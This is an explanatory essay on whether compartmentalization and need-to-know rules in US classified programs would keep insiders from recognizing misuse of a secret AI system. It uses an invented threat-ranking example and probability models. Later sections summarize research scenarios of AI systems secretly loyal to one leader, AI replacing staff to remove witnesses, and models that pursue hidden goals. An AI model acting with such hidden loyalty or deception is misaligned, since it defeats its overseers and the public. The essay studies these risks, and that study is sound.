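# Compartmentalization, Need-to-Know and Whether Insiders Can Recognize Misuse of AI

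## What do compartmentalization and need-to-know mean in practice?

Compartmentalization means dividing a program's information into parts and giving each person access to only some of them. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and weapons laboratories use it so that a single leak, theft or defection exposes only some of the information. In the United States it goes together with need-to-know, the rule that people with a security clearance may see information only if their official tasks require it.

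Both rules now apply to artificial intelligence (AI). US agencies run AI models on classified networks, and an advisory commission to Congress has urged the government to lead the building of far more capable ones. Secrecy makes a program harder to steal from, but it may also make the program harder for its own staff to judge. Suppose the officials in charge of a secret AI program misused it, meaning they used it to break the law or to gain or keep power without lawful authority. An insider (anyone who works on the program or supplies it) would have to see enough to recognize the misuse before objecting, and how much each insider sees depends on the access rules.

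### Clearance and need-to-know

The main US rules on secrecy are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009. It was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) named it as the source of the classification rules. ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, is the part of the National Archives that oversees classification across the government. The order sets three classification levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do.

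A person may see classified information only if an agency head or their designee has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person has a need-to-know. The finding of eligibility, usually called a clearance, follows a background investigation and establishes how far the government trusts the person in general. The order defines need-to-know more narrowly, as a determination by the executive branch that someone must see specific information to carry out, or help with, "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Russian submarines is therefore not entitled to read Top Secret files about a cyber operation against Iran.

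The word "lawful" means that, on paper, nobody can have a need-to-know for carrying out a crime. But an official has to determine who has a need-to-know, and that official may be wrong about the law or indifferent to it.

The order also requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to everyone who meets the three conditions, while preventing unnecessary access. How an agency balances these two duties depends heavily on how sensitive it believes the material to be.

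### Compartments and reading in

Need-to-know decisions about ordinary classified material are informal. The Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995) assigns them to "an authorized holder" of the information, so a colleague with the file can decide whether another cleared colleague needs it. Access to more sensitive material is formally restricted to people named on a list.

One such barrier protects sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence about or derived from sources and methods such as intercepted communications or spy satellites. SCI is divided into separate compartments and is not a fourth classification level above Top Secret. Access to one compartment does not automatically give a person access to another.

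The other barrier is the special access program, a classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level alone would require. Unless the President authorizes otherwise, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretaries of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy, or their principal deputies may create one. Only the Director of National Intelligence may create programs about intelligence sources and methods. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that the normal access rules would not protect it. The order also requires these officials to keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum" and the number of people with access to each one "reasonably small".

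Officials speak of a person being "read in" to a compartment, meaning formally admitted to it. The usual steps are these:

1. Someone already inside the program nominates the person and states which task requires the access. The Department of Defense (2015) gave this step a formal name, the Special Access Program Nomination Process.
2. Security staff check the nominee's clearance and background, and an official with authority over the program approves or refuses.
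3. A security officer briefs the person on the program and on how to protect it. The Department of Defense manual on SCI uses the word "indoctrination" for this.
4. The person signs a secrecy agreement specific to the program, on top of the general nondisclosure agreement.
5. The security officer adds the person's name to the access list. From then on the person may discuss the program with others on the list and with nobody else.

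Nominees usually learn what the program does only near the end of this sequence, after others have decided that they belong in it. Large programs may also have their own internal compartments, so a read-in engineer can work for years on one component without learning what nearby colleagues do with it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) contains the current security procedures for these programs.

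### Who decides, and who checks the decider

The officials who run a program largely control its access list. This works reasonably well against spies and careless contractors, because program managers know best which task needs which information, but it works less well when the threat is the program manager or the manager's superior. An employee who suspects wrongdoing in a neighboring compartment would have to show a need to look into it, and the official who decides whether that need is valid may be the one under suspicion.

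Most of the checks in the White House order depend on the same few offices. Each year, the agency head or principal deputy must review every special access program, and these are the same officials who have the power to create such programs. ISOO's director also has a right of access, but an agency head may limit it to the director and one other ISOO employee or, for extraordinarily sensitive programs, to the director alone. If an agency believes that even this would pose an exceptional risk, it can recommend that the President deny ISOO access, and ISOO gets none while the President considers the matter. An official who knowingly creates or continues a special access program contrary to the order faces sanctions up to removal, but ISOO's director reports violations to the agency itself, which decides what to do.

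Members of the public can request the declassification of particular records, except those that originated with the sitting President or the White House staff, but they may wait a long time. According to ISOO, the interagency panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 cases pending in August 2026, over half of them because agencies had missed their own deadlines. Records of permanent historical value generally lose their classification after 25 years, though there are exemptions, for example for information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Neither process would help anyone catch misuse while it was happening. Congress is the main check on ongoing misuse from outside the executive branch.

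### How many members of Congress learn of a program

The Pentagon sorts its special access programs into three kinds, which differ in what the government will acknowledge publicly and in who receives the reports Congress requires.

| Kind | What the government admits | Who in Congress receives the required reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | The program exists; its details stay secret | The defense committees |
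| Unacknowledged | Nothing, including whether the program exists | The defense committees |
| Waived | Nothing, as for an unacknowledged program | The chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee, for whatever the reports leave out |

The reporting duty comes from 10 U.S.C. 119, the section of the U.S. Code on congressional oversight of special access programs. The "defense committees" are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the defense subcommittees of the two Appropriations committees. Together they have well over a hundred members. By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense must send them a short description of every program, its major milestones, its cost so far and its expected cost over the coming years. A separate report, due by February 1, must justify each new program. No program may start until the Secretary has notified the committees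 and 30 days have passed.

These reports tell Congress what programs it is funding and what they cost. Nothing in the list obliges the Pentagon to report whom it used a system against last month, or on whose orders. Members of Congress can ask, but they first have to know that the system was used.

The waiver greatly reduces the number of people informed. If the Secretary determines that including certain information would harm national security, the Secretary may leave it out, case by case, but must give it and the reason for omitting it to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. That is 12 posts if the two subcommittees are counted separately and eight if they are not. One member may hold two of the posts, so the number of people can be lower. They come from both parties, which gives the minority at least some view of what the administration is doing.

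On its wording, the waiver covers the contents of the reports and not the 30-day rule, so the full committees should still learn that a new program exists, if little more. Under the U.S. Code, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, may also waive the advance notice and inform only the chairs and ranking members. A December 2021 provision in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, however, forbids the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to limit the defense committees' access to any classified program in those committees' jurisdiction. It does not state how that ban fits with the waiver.

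In March 2022, Congress passed a catch-all rule for sensitive programs outside the Pentagon, the nuclear agency, the intelligence agencies and the other departments with their own reporting laws. The rule, titled *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* in the U.S. Code, also covers programs set up at the direction of the President. The body running such a program must notify the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader, and it may not spend any money on the program until it has briefed them. If a President placed a secret AI project in its own new office, this rule could well apply, and it would give only those four members of Congress a right to hear of the project.

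Congress can also question the companies that work on a program, but in November 2026 the White House restricted how they can respond. According to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026), Executive Order 14438 requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of any congressional request about their work for the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency deems privileged, and those that refuse risk losing their contracts. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", and the courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. Until they do, an AI developer with a federal contract has a strong commercial reason to check with the White House before answering a committee.

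### Two meanings of "classified AI program"

The phrase can refer to something that exists or to something that, as far as the public record goes, does not.

When commercial AI models are put to classified use, a company trains a model and sells access to an agency, which runs it on a classified network and applies it to secret material. The Pentagon has contracts for this with several AI developers. The company's staff know the model well, but much of what is hidden from them is how it is used. Even basic facts about who is in charge can become hard for the public to find. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in late November that the Pentagon's AI office had removed most of its leadership from its website. Spokespersons would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI platform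 for command and intelligence, which Palantir built.

The other meaning is a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches the best humans at all cognitive work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of economic ties with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In such a project, the government would direct the model's training as well as its use. It could classify the model's capabilities, and far fewer people outside the project would be able to guess them.

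At the end of 2026 this remains a proposal. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets a policy of working "collaboratively with the private sector". CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that developers can choose whether to give the government early access to new models, for up to 30 days, and that the order rules out any licensing scheme. The Pentagon's AI office became the "Super Intelligence Office" in the autumn, after an order to replace the term "AI" in official usage. As Vincent notes, the change marks no technical milestone, and the office's existing programs continue. The government would not announce an unacknowledged project, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence against one than it would be against, say, a new highway program.

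The proposal's supporters already recognize that oversight is a problem. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how such a project might work. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab, and they want far tighter security around the research. They also warn that traditional checks and balances were not designed for a technology that concentrates power to this degree, and call for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command to keep any one person or group from using it unchecked. Their finding about China rests partly on interviews with unnamed people, which makes it hard to verify.

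Two claims are at issue. The first is that compartments protect secrets, because a spy, a thief or a disgruntled employee can give away only what he or she has seen. For a powerful AI model, the loss could be very large. The second claim is that compartments hide abuse, because people who see only their own part may never learn what the whole is for, and those who control the access list can keep them from finding out. Both claims could be true, so the question is how much protection each restriction provides and how many potential witnesses it removes.

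## Why might insiders fail to recognize misuse of a classified AI program?

Insiders can object to misuse only if they recognize it, meaning that they see enough to conclude, with good reason, that it is happening. Critics of compartmentalization argue that most insiders in a classified AI program would never get that far, even if all of them were honest and good at their jobs. The argument has four steps:

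1. To recognize misuse, a person usually needs three facts: what the system is doing, against whom or for whom, and on what legal authority.
2. Compartments tend to give these facts to different people.
3. Someone who has one fact often cannot get the others, because they assume that somebody else has checked, may not compare notes, and take a risk by asking.
4. As a result, few people outside the leadership can recognize misuse, and the leaders may be the ones responsible for it.

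An insider who does recognize misuse may still keep quiet, but that is a separate problem.

### The three facts

Insiders can rarely recognize misuse from one fact. For example, a technician who knows only that a system records phone calls has no reason for suspicion, since lawful wiretaps do the same. If the technician learns that the target is a journalist, the wiretap looks more suspicious, but a court may have approved it in an espionage case. The technician has good reason to think the wiretap is illegal only after learning that no court approved it. A lawyer in the same program may know exactly what the court approved but assume that the technicians stay within it.

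Ordinary security practice divides the facts needed to recognize misuse among different people, even when nobody intends to hide a crime. *Protecting Against Leakers* (Schneier, 2013) lists compartmentalization first among ways to guard against untrustworthy staff. An engineer can usually build a system without knowing its targets, and an operator can run it without reading the legal opinion behind it.

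### An invented example: ranking people as threats

Suppose an intelligence agency adapts a commercial AI model to rank people by how dangerous they are. Officially, the program covers foreigners suspected of planning attacks in the United States, but the agency's director also uses it to find the journalists, protest organizers and civil servants who could cause the President the most trouble, so the agency can watch them. Five people work on separate parts of the program.

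| Role | What this person sees | Why it looks innocent | What they would have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Travel, payment and phone records to merge, with ID numbers in place of names | Counterterrorism programs routinely merge records | Whose records these are |
| Trainer | Thousands of past cases, each with a danger score that the model must learn to predict | It is a standard ranking task | That many high scorers organized protests and never planned violence |
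| Tester | The model's scores for a test group of foreign suspects | The scores are accurate | That the agency also runs the model on other people |
| Operator | Lists of names from another office, and the rankings that come back | The names could belong to suspects in a case the operator cannot see | Who these people are, and that no such case exists |
| Lawyer | A memo about a tool for ranking foreign suspects | The law allows what the memo describes | That the lists include people the memo leaves out |

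The operator and the lawyer could expose the scheme by talking to each other for a few minutes, because the operator has the names and the lawyer knows which names the law allows. The director could therefore let most of the staff talk freely and concentrate on keeping these two apart. Replacing the names with ID numbers before the lists reach the operator would be even safer for the director, and it probably wouldn't look suspicious because it is a normal way to protect people's privacy.

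Two features of AI make the parts harder to interpret than they would be in older software. First, a programmer reading a conventional ranking program can find the rule that adds points for attending a protest, but a trained model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers (its weights) that people cannot simply read. Second, a general-purpose model may need no retraining for a new use. If the director's office can get its rankings by typing different instructions, the trainer and the tester will see nothing new.

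### How many people would hold all three facts?

The number of potential witnesses can fall quickly as fewer staff know each fact. Suppose a program has 200 staff, a share *q* of them knows each of the three facts, and knowing one fact makes a person no more or less likely to know another. The expected share who know all three is then *q*³, or 200*q*³ people.

| Share of staff each fact reaches (*q*) | People who know any given fact | Expected number who know all three | Chance that nobody does |
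|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160 | 102 | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | Practically zero |
| 0.2 | 40 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 | 82% |

Lowering *q* from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the number of people who know each fact by 60%, but the number who know all three by 94%. A security officer who tightens each compartment moderately, for good reasons, could therefore remove nearly all the potential witnesses without noticing.

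These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has published the real values for a classified AI program, and in practice access is not independent, since leaders see everything. Suppose that 10 leaders know all three facts and that each fact also reaches a different 30 people. Each fact still reaches 40 people, as it does at *q* = 0.2, but only the leaders know all three. If the same 40 people received all the facts, there would be 40 potential witnesses. Whether insiders can recognize misuse therefore depends on both the share of staff who know each fact and whether anyone outside the group directing the misuse knows all three.

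### Why someone with a suspicion may not pursue it

Staff in a secret program expect to see things they cannot explain. When an instruction looks odd, there is usually a justification for it in another compartment, such as a court order or a presidential directive. The operator in the example might notice a well-known journalist's name on a list and reasonably assume that a lawyer has approved it.

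A recent fraud at the CIA shows how far this trust can extend. David Rush, a senior officer, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Ex-CIA official with gold, cash stash pleads guilty to fraud* reports that prosecutors said he invented a classified program and a separate "sensitive government activity", and obtained $193 million through the scheme. He spent the money on gold bars, watches, Florida properties and other things. The Washington Post's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Rush had read two colleagues into the sham program, which kept them from discussing it with others. It was unclear whether they knew it was fake. Origo's *Mint a filmekben* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the US reporting, adds that he persuaded one of them to move cash and gold into the program by saying the money would keep the government running after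 a disaster.

According to Origo, the FBI searched Rush's home after the CIA began to doubt that he had served in the naval reserve, so the investigation seems to have begun with his résumé rather than with a colleague who realized something was wrong with the program. Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, wrote before the plea that secrecy may have shielded the alleged misconduct from colleagues without access. The case is weaker evidence about a large AI program, because Rush's program produced nothing and needed hardly any staff. A working system has engineers and operators who see at least some of what it does.

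The secrecy agreement for each compartment limits what colleagues can tell one another. A data engineer and an operator may eat lunch together every day, but if they belong to different compartments, they could both lose their clearances, and therefore their jobs, for comparing their work. They would have to take that risk before knowing whether there was any misuse to find.

Asking through official channels is safer but may not help much, since the official who decides on access may be the person the employee suspects. The question can also make the employee look suspicious. Real spies ask about things outside their job, so security staff have reason to treat such curiosity as a warning sign. There is little public evidence on how often this deters honest questions.

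### Structural secrecy at NASA

Some of these problems arise even in organizations that are trying to share information. A well-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to stop hot gas escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

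After the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's documents and concluded that managers had followed the rules. The usual explanation had been that they broke the rules and hid the danger to keep to the schedule. The shuttle's boosters had been coming back damaged for years, and hardly anyone outside the group that worked on them understood how serious this was. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) attributes this partly to "structural secrecy", the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing and understanding what others in it do. Large organizations divide their work among units, which may be far apart and use different technical language. Senior staff get summaries that leave things out, and rules that require wide distribution of information can give people more paper than they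 read.

NASA had tried to guard against this. Before each launch, the engineers responsible for a component had to defend their risk assessment to outsiders whose only job was to find flaws in it, and separate safety panels oversaw the technical work. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the engineers for the underlying analysis. As Vaughan puts it, they "could only challenge what was presented to them". When the booster group defended its design with data, launch after launch, the reviewers came to accept it.

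The reviewers are much like the lawyer in the threat-ranking example, who can assess only what is in the memo. A classified program has all of NASA's ordinary obstacles, plus legal penalties for getting around them. It also has fewer reviewers, and they may not know who the others are.

Still, the Challenger case only partly supports the argument about compartments. The booster engineers had the damage data, and for years they too judged the risk acceptable. Each new problem looked slightly different from the last, and each time they found a cause and a fix. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance." Something similar could happen in the threat-ranking program if its lists grew slowly, from foreign suspects to their American contacts and then to the contacts' lawyers, with each addition looking like a small step. More access might not help staff who had become used to each step.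 But the engineers were looking for a subtle technical fault, and a list of the President's critics should be much easier to recognize as a problem.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank hit its wing during launch. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) found that the organizational causes matched those of the Challenger disaster. Worried engineers asked for high-resolution pictures from military satellites while the shuttle was still in orbit. Managers turned them down, having decided without adequate data that the damage did not threaten the flight. The engineers had a reasonable suspicion and knew what evidence would settle it, but other people controlled access to it.

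### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that the groups able to judge a secret AI project could be much smaller than NASA's. He guessed that AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their results secret for longer because they would fear public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

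During that time, he predicted, only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams in an internal silo would know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would assess whether the systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive-branch officials would read the reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. The White House would bring in few outside experts because any of them could leak information.

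Kokotajlo also explains why the project's leaders would want to tell the President about it. If they hid it from him and someone blew the whistle, he might shut it down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and had to be kept from China, his first thought would be that the whistleblower was a traitor.

The essay is mostly about AI systems that secretly pursue goals their makers did not intend. It also applies to human misuse, because the same few people could instruct an obedient AGI to help them take over the government. The decisions the essay says they would face include whether to let the security team use AI to identify possible leakers, and whether to track who does what with the models. Without such tracking, even an insider with wide access might have trouble finding out what the system had done. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies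 use their own models internally, also warns that a small group could use such systems to overthrow an elected government. It recommends sharing more information with selected insiders and outsiders.

In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader doubted that there would be much left to hide, since the next advances, such as better memory and fewer made-up answers, were easy to predict. Another thought that people in the industry and investors basically knew what was happening, although others could dismiss it as hype without a more credible source. Both objections carry some weight when the secret is what a model can do, but less when it is how someone uses the model. An outsider might correctly guess that a project has AGI without knowing that its director is using it to rank journalists.

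Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his predictions, and the "few dozen" is his estimate. A large government project might well have more people evaluating its models. But if their job is to test the models, even a staff of hundreds might include no one who knows how officials use the results.

### Misuse that is plain from one compartment

Compartmentalization is least likely to prevent insiders from recognizing misuse when the misuse is obvious. An operator who saw a list of every senator from the opposition party, or a request to draft blackmail letters to a judge, would know something was wrong without reading a legal memo. If each of 200 staff independently has a 20% chance of knowing any given fact (*q* = 0.2), then on average 40 people could recognize misuse that takes one fact to identify, compared with 8 if it takes two facts and 1.6 if it takes three.

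Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects technical teams to be the first to learn of emerging risks in a government-led project, including misuse by a model's own developers. She proposes that these teams report to the project's leadership and to internal audit and risk-monitoring teams, both at regular intervals and whenever a model shows certain dangerous capabilities. These reports would catch some problems early, but a tester could truthfully report that a model is very good at ranking people without knowing whom the agency is using it to rank.

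A careful misuser would also avoid obvious forms of misuse. The director could send the senators' names in small batches, mixed with those of real suspects, so that no operator saw more than one or two. This takes effort and leaves more records. Compartments therefore probably hide misuse best when it resembles the program's lawful work, as secret surveillance of the wrong people does.

### Inference and gossip

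People also learn things that the rules are supposed to keep from them. In 2019 an intelligence official filed a whistleblower complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. RealClearInvestigations' *Whistlegate Reveals Some Very Chatty Minders of State Secrets* (2019), an article critical of the official, argued that he probably had no need-to-know, because he got his information from White House and State Department officials. If so, he could file the complaint only because other people had ignored the need-to-know rule.

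Talking to colleagues can greatly increase the chance of learning all three facts. At *q* = 0.2, any one person has a 0.8% chance of knowing all three. Among five colleagues, the chance that at least one knows a given fact is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they tell each other everything they know, the chance that they have all three facts is 67% cubed, about 30%. This again assumes that access is independent, but compartments group people who know the same fact, so five data engineers who talk to each other may have only one fact between them.

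Senior insiders probably share information more freely than junior ones. RealClearInvestigations notes that the government hesitates to punish top officials for doing so. A junior engineer at a contractor has less reason to expect leniency and may also know fewer people in other compartments.

### False alarms

Insiders with a partial view can also mistake lawful activity for misuse. An operator who sees a journalist on a threat list may be looking at a lawful investigation of someone who works for a foreign intelligence service. An engineer who finds thousands of Americans' records in a dataset may not know that a court approved the use of those records, or that the records belong to staff who agreed to security monitoring.

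If misuse is rare, most alarms will be false even when the staff are fairly good judges. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 secret programs involve misuse, and that a typical insider would see something suspicious in 80% of those and in 10% of the lawful ones. Then 8 misused programs and 99 lawful ones will look suspicious, so an insider who raises the alarm will be right about 7% of the time. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever lawful programs greatly outnumber misused ones.

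Officials who receive reports of suspected misuse will learn to expect an innocent explanation, and so will colleagues who hear about the outcome. People who assume that someone has approved whatever looks odd are usually right, which makes it hard to argue them out of the assumption. It could help insiders a great deal to be able to check whether a court or a lawyer had approved the specific list in front of them. If that check cleared 90% of the lawful programs that looked suspicious, about 10 false alarms would remain alongside the 8 real ones, and an insider who still had doubts after checking would be right about 45% of the time.

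## How many people does a misuser need, and how does secrecy change that number?

An official who wants to misuse a classified AI program usually needs other people to do some of the work. Any of them can refuse, and those who understand what the work is for can also report it. AI could reduce the number of people needed, and compartments reduce the share who understand the work's purpose.

### Why rulers depend on other people

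*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research group Forethought, starts from the premise that even dictators need others to carry out their orders. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and this spreads power through society. A civil servant who thinks an order is illegitimate can use discretion in carrying it out, refuse it, or tell outsiders about it.

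Rulers also have to give people a reason to help them. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson explains that leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power need a broad coalition, so they need an ideology or a plausible excuse for each step. This rules out the most brazen steps. Soldiers who seize power have a similar problem afterward. In Ghana, one military government returned power to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how the military ran the country.

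Plotters do not need everyone, though. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains that soldiers generally do not want to fight each other, so they try to side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and some important buildings and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who prefer the old government may go along, because each believes that the others have switched sides. A common tactic is to call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present supports the coup, and see whether anyone objects.

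Someone misusing a secret program would also need active help from a few people and silence from the rest. Compartments make silence more likely even among people who know about the misuse. An engineer who discovers it cannot easily find out whether colleagues in other compartments know or would support a complaint, and may wrongly conclude that nobody else objects.

### How AI could reduce the need for people

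Forethought's April 2025 report argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways: by replacing staff, by hiding whom an AI system really serves, and by giving a few people exclusive use of the best systems. The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks like planning, hacking and weapons design, a level far beyond the systems available at the time.

Replacing staff is the simplest of these. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would hurt productivity. The company's leaders can then give it legal orders that a human engineer might have refused. In another scenario, a popular president replaces officials across the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives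 first and do little to check whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but this doesn't stop him.

A secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to work for the government but really works for one person, is harder to spot. In 2025, adding such a loyalty to a leading model would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI systems did that work, a chief executive could order it without any other human knowing. That model could then help build its successors and give them the same loyalty, until the military was using systems that would obey the executive in a crisis. Testing might catch this, but the testers might have weaker AI than the company.

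Exclusive access means a few people can use much more powerful AI than anyone else. Forethought expects companies and governments to restrict the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, even among their own staff. Senior leaders could then demand an exemption for themselves on security or productivity grounds. If AI took over the research, human researchers would no longer need the newest models for their jobs, and leaders could cite need-to-know as a reason to cut off their access.

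These scenarios are invented, and we can't test them directly against history because no ruler has had such systems. One objection is that AI replacing civil servants might refuse illegal orders at least as well as they do. Forethought agrees that militaries and governments would face pressure to build systems that follow the law. But laws can be ambiguous, especially in a constitutional crisis, and a war could push a government to deploy systems before testing them properly.

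Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same choice about a suspicious order, whereas civil servants would each decide separately. Using a mix of different models would help, but perhaps not enough. When AXRP's host suggested that diverse AI systems would be harder to use for a coup, Davidson replied that 10% of the systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

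The share of a company's work that AI does is a poor guide to how many potential witnesses remain. AI could write nearly all of the code while engineers still chose the tasks and reviewed the results, so as many people as before would know what the code was for. But a leader could also give one sensitive project entirely to AI while thousands of employees worked on everything else, and then nobody except the leader would know about that project.

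### Cooperators and informed cooperators

An informed cooperator is someone who does work the misuse requires and understands what that work is for. Automation reduces the number of cooperators a misuser needs, and compartmentalization reduces the share of them who are informed.

The agency director who secretly ranks the President's critics could hide the names from the operator behind ID numbers, or could eliminate the operator by having an AI agent take the lists straight from the director's office.

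Replacing the operator with an AI agent is safer for the director in the long run. An operator who has handled only ID numbers may still learn the truth later, from a colleague or a news story, and could then tell investigators when the lists arrived and who sent them. The operator could also resign at a bad time for unrelated reasons. An AI agent would do neither, although its usage logs could be damaging if someone independent of the director kept them.

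However, dividing work into compartments is much easier than replacing people with AI. It needs no new technology, and secret programs already do it, whereas replacing people requires AI that can reliably do their jobs.

### The chance that someone acts

A simple formula combines the two reductions. As before, *q* is the share of staff who know each of the three facts needed to recognize misuse, and a given person has a *q*³ chance of knowing all three if access is independent. Let *N* be the number of staff and *r* the chance that a person who understands the misuse refuses to take part or reports it. The rest follows in three steps:

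1. The chance that a given person both understands and acts is *r* × *q*³.
2. If people decide independently, the chance that none of the *N* staff does so is (1 − *rq*³)^*N*.
3. The chance that at least one does is therefore *P* = 1 − (1 − *rq*³)^*N*.

The table assumes that *r* is 5%, so that only one in 20 of those who understand would do anything about it.

| Share of staff each fact reaches (*q*) | *P* with 200 staff | *P* with 20 staff |
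|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 99.9% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.8% |

In a program of 200 people with no compartments, someone will almost certainly act, even if 95% of those who understand would stay quiet. Cutting the staff to 20 lowers the chance to 64%, which would still deter many misusers. Cutting *q* to 0.2 while keeping all 200 staff lowers it to 8%. With both changes, it is less than 1%.

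Compartments have a large effect because *q* is cubed. Halving *q* cuts the expected number of people who understand and act by seven eighths, from 10 to 1.25 in the program of 200. The leaders would have to replace 175 of the 200 staff to get the same reduction through automation alone. People would notice that many replacements, whereas tighter compartments look like good security.

The two reductions can also work against each other. When AI takes over most of a program's tasks, each remaining employee may supervise work that several people used to do. One engineer might check the data, the training and the results, and so see much more than any of the staff did before. If automation cuts the staff from 200 to 20 but raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.5, *P* rises from 8% to 12%. To prevent this, a misuser would have to redraw the compartments after automating, or automate so much that nobody is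 left to see how the parts fit together.

*P* also depends heavily on *r*. With 200 staff and *q* at 0.2, *P* is about 2% if *r* is 1%, and about 27% if *r* is 20%. Even if everyone who understood were certain to act, *P* would be only 80%, because there is a 20% chance that nobody understands.

Compartments may also make people less willing to act on misuse they recognize. If only five people know a secret and it gets out, investigators have five suspects, so a potential whistleblower in a small compartment has good reason to expect to be caught. If this lowered *r* from 5% to 2% in a program with 200 staff and *q* at 0.5, *P* would fall from 71% to 39%.

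### Staff chosen for loyalty

The formula treats each person's decision as independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Officials who control an access list may pick people who agree with them or owe them favors, and staff who object may leave.

Suppose there is an even chance that the leaders picked the whole staff for loyalty, in which case nobody would ever act, and that otherwise *r* is 5% as before. Every figure in the table then falls by half. With 200 staff and no compartments, *P* is 50%, and neither hiring more people nor telling them more can raise it above that. Adding people to a group that shares the same loyalty therefore provides almost no extra protection.

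Loyalty also explains why a small *N* could be worse than the table suggests. A director may know 10 people well enough to be sure of them, but hardly anyone can vouch personally for 200. If automation cut the number of people the director needed from 200 to 10, choosing people who would never object would also be much easier. Conversely, a few staff appointed by someone else could be a stronger safeguard than dozens chosen by the director.

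### What exposed conspiracies suggest about *r*

It is hard to find real values of *r* for secret programs, because abuses that nobody reports mostly stay unknown. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated something related. He wanted to show that very large alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have leaked. His model gives each conspirator the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident, and assumes that one leak is enough. If the number of conspirators *N* stays constant, the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

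*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM program, which collected internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
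| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| The FBI laboratory's use of unreliable forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest of these rates, he calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. The limit fell to 1,257 people for 10 years and 628 for 20. He concluded that conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people know about them, and less because those people are unusually discreet. If he is right, a misuser's best protection is to reduce the number of informed people, as compartments do.

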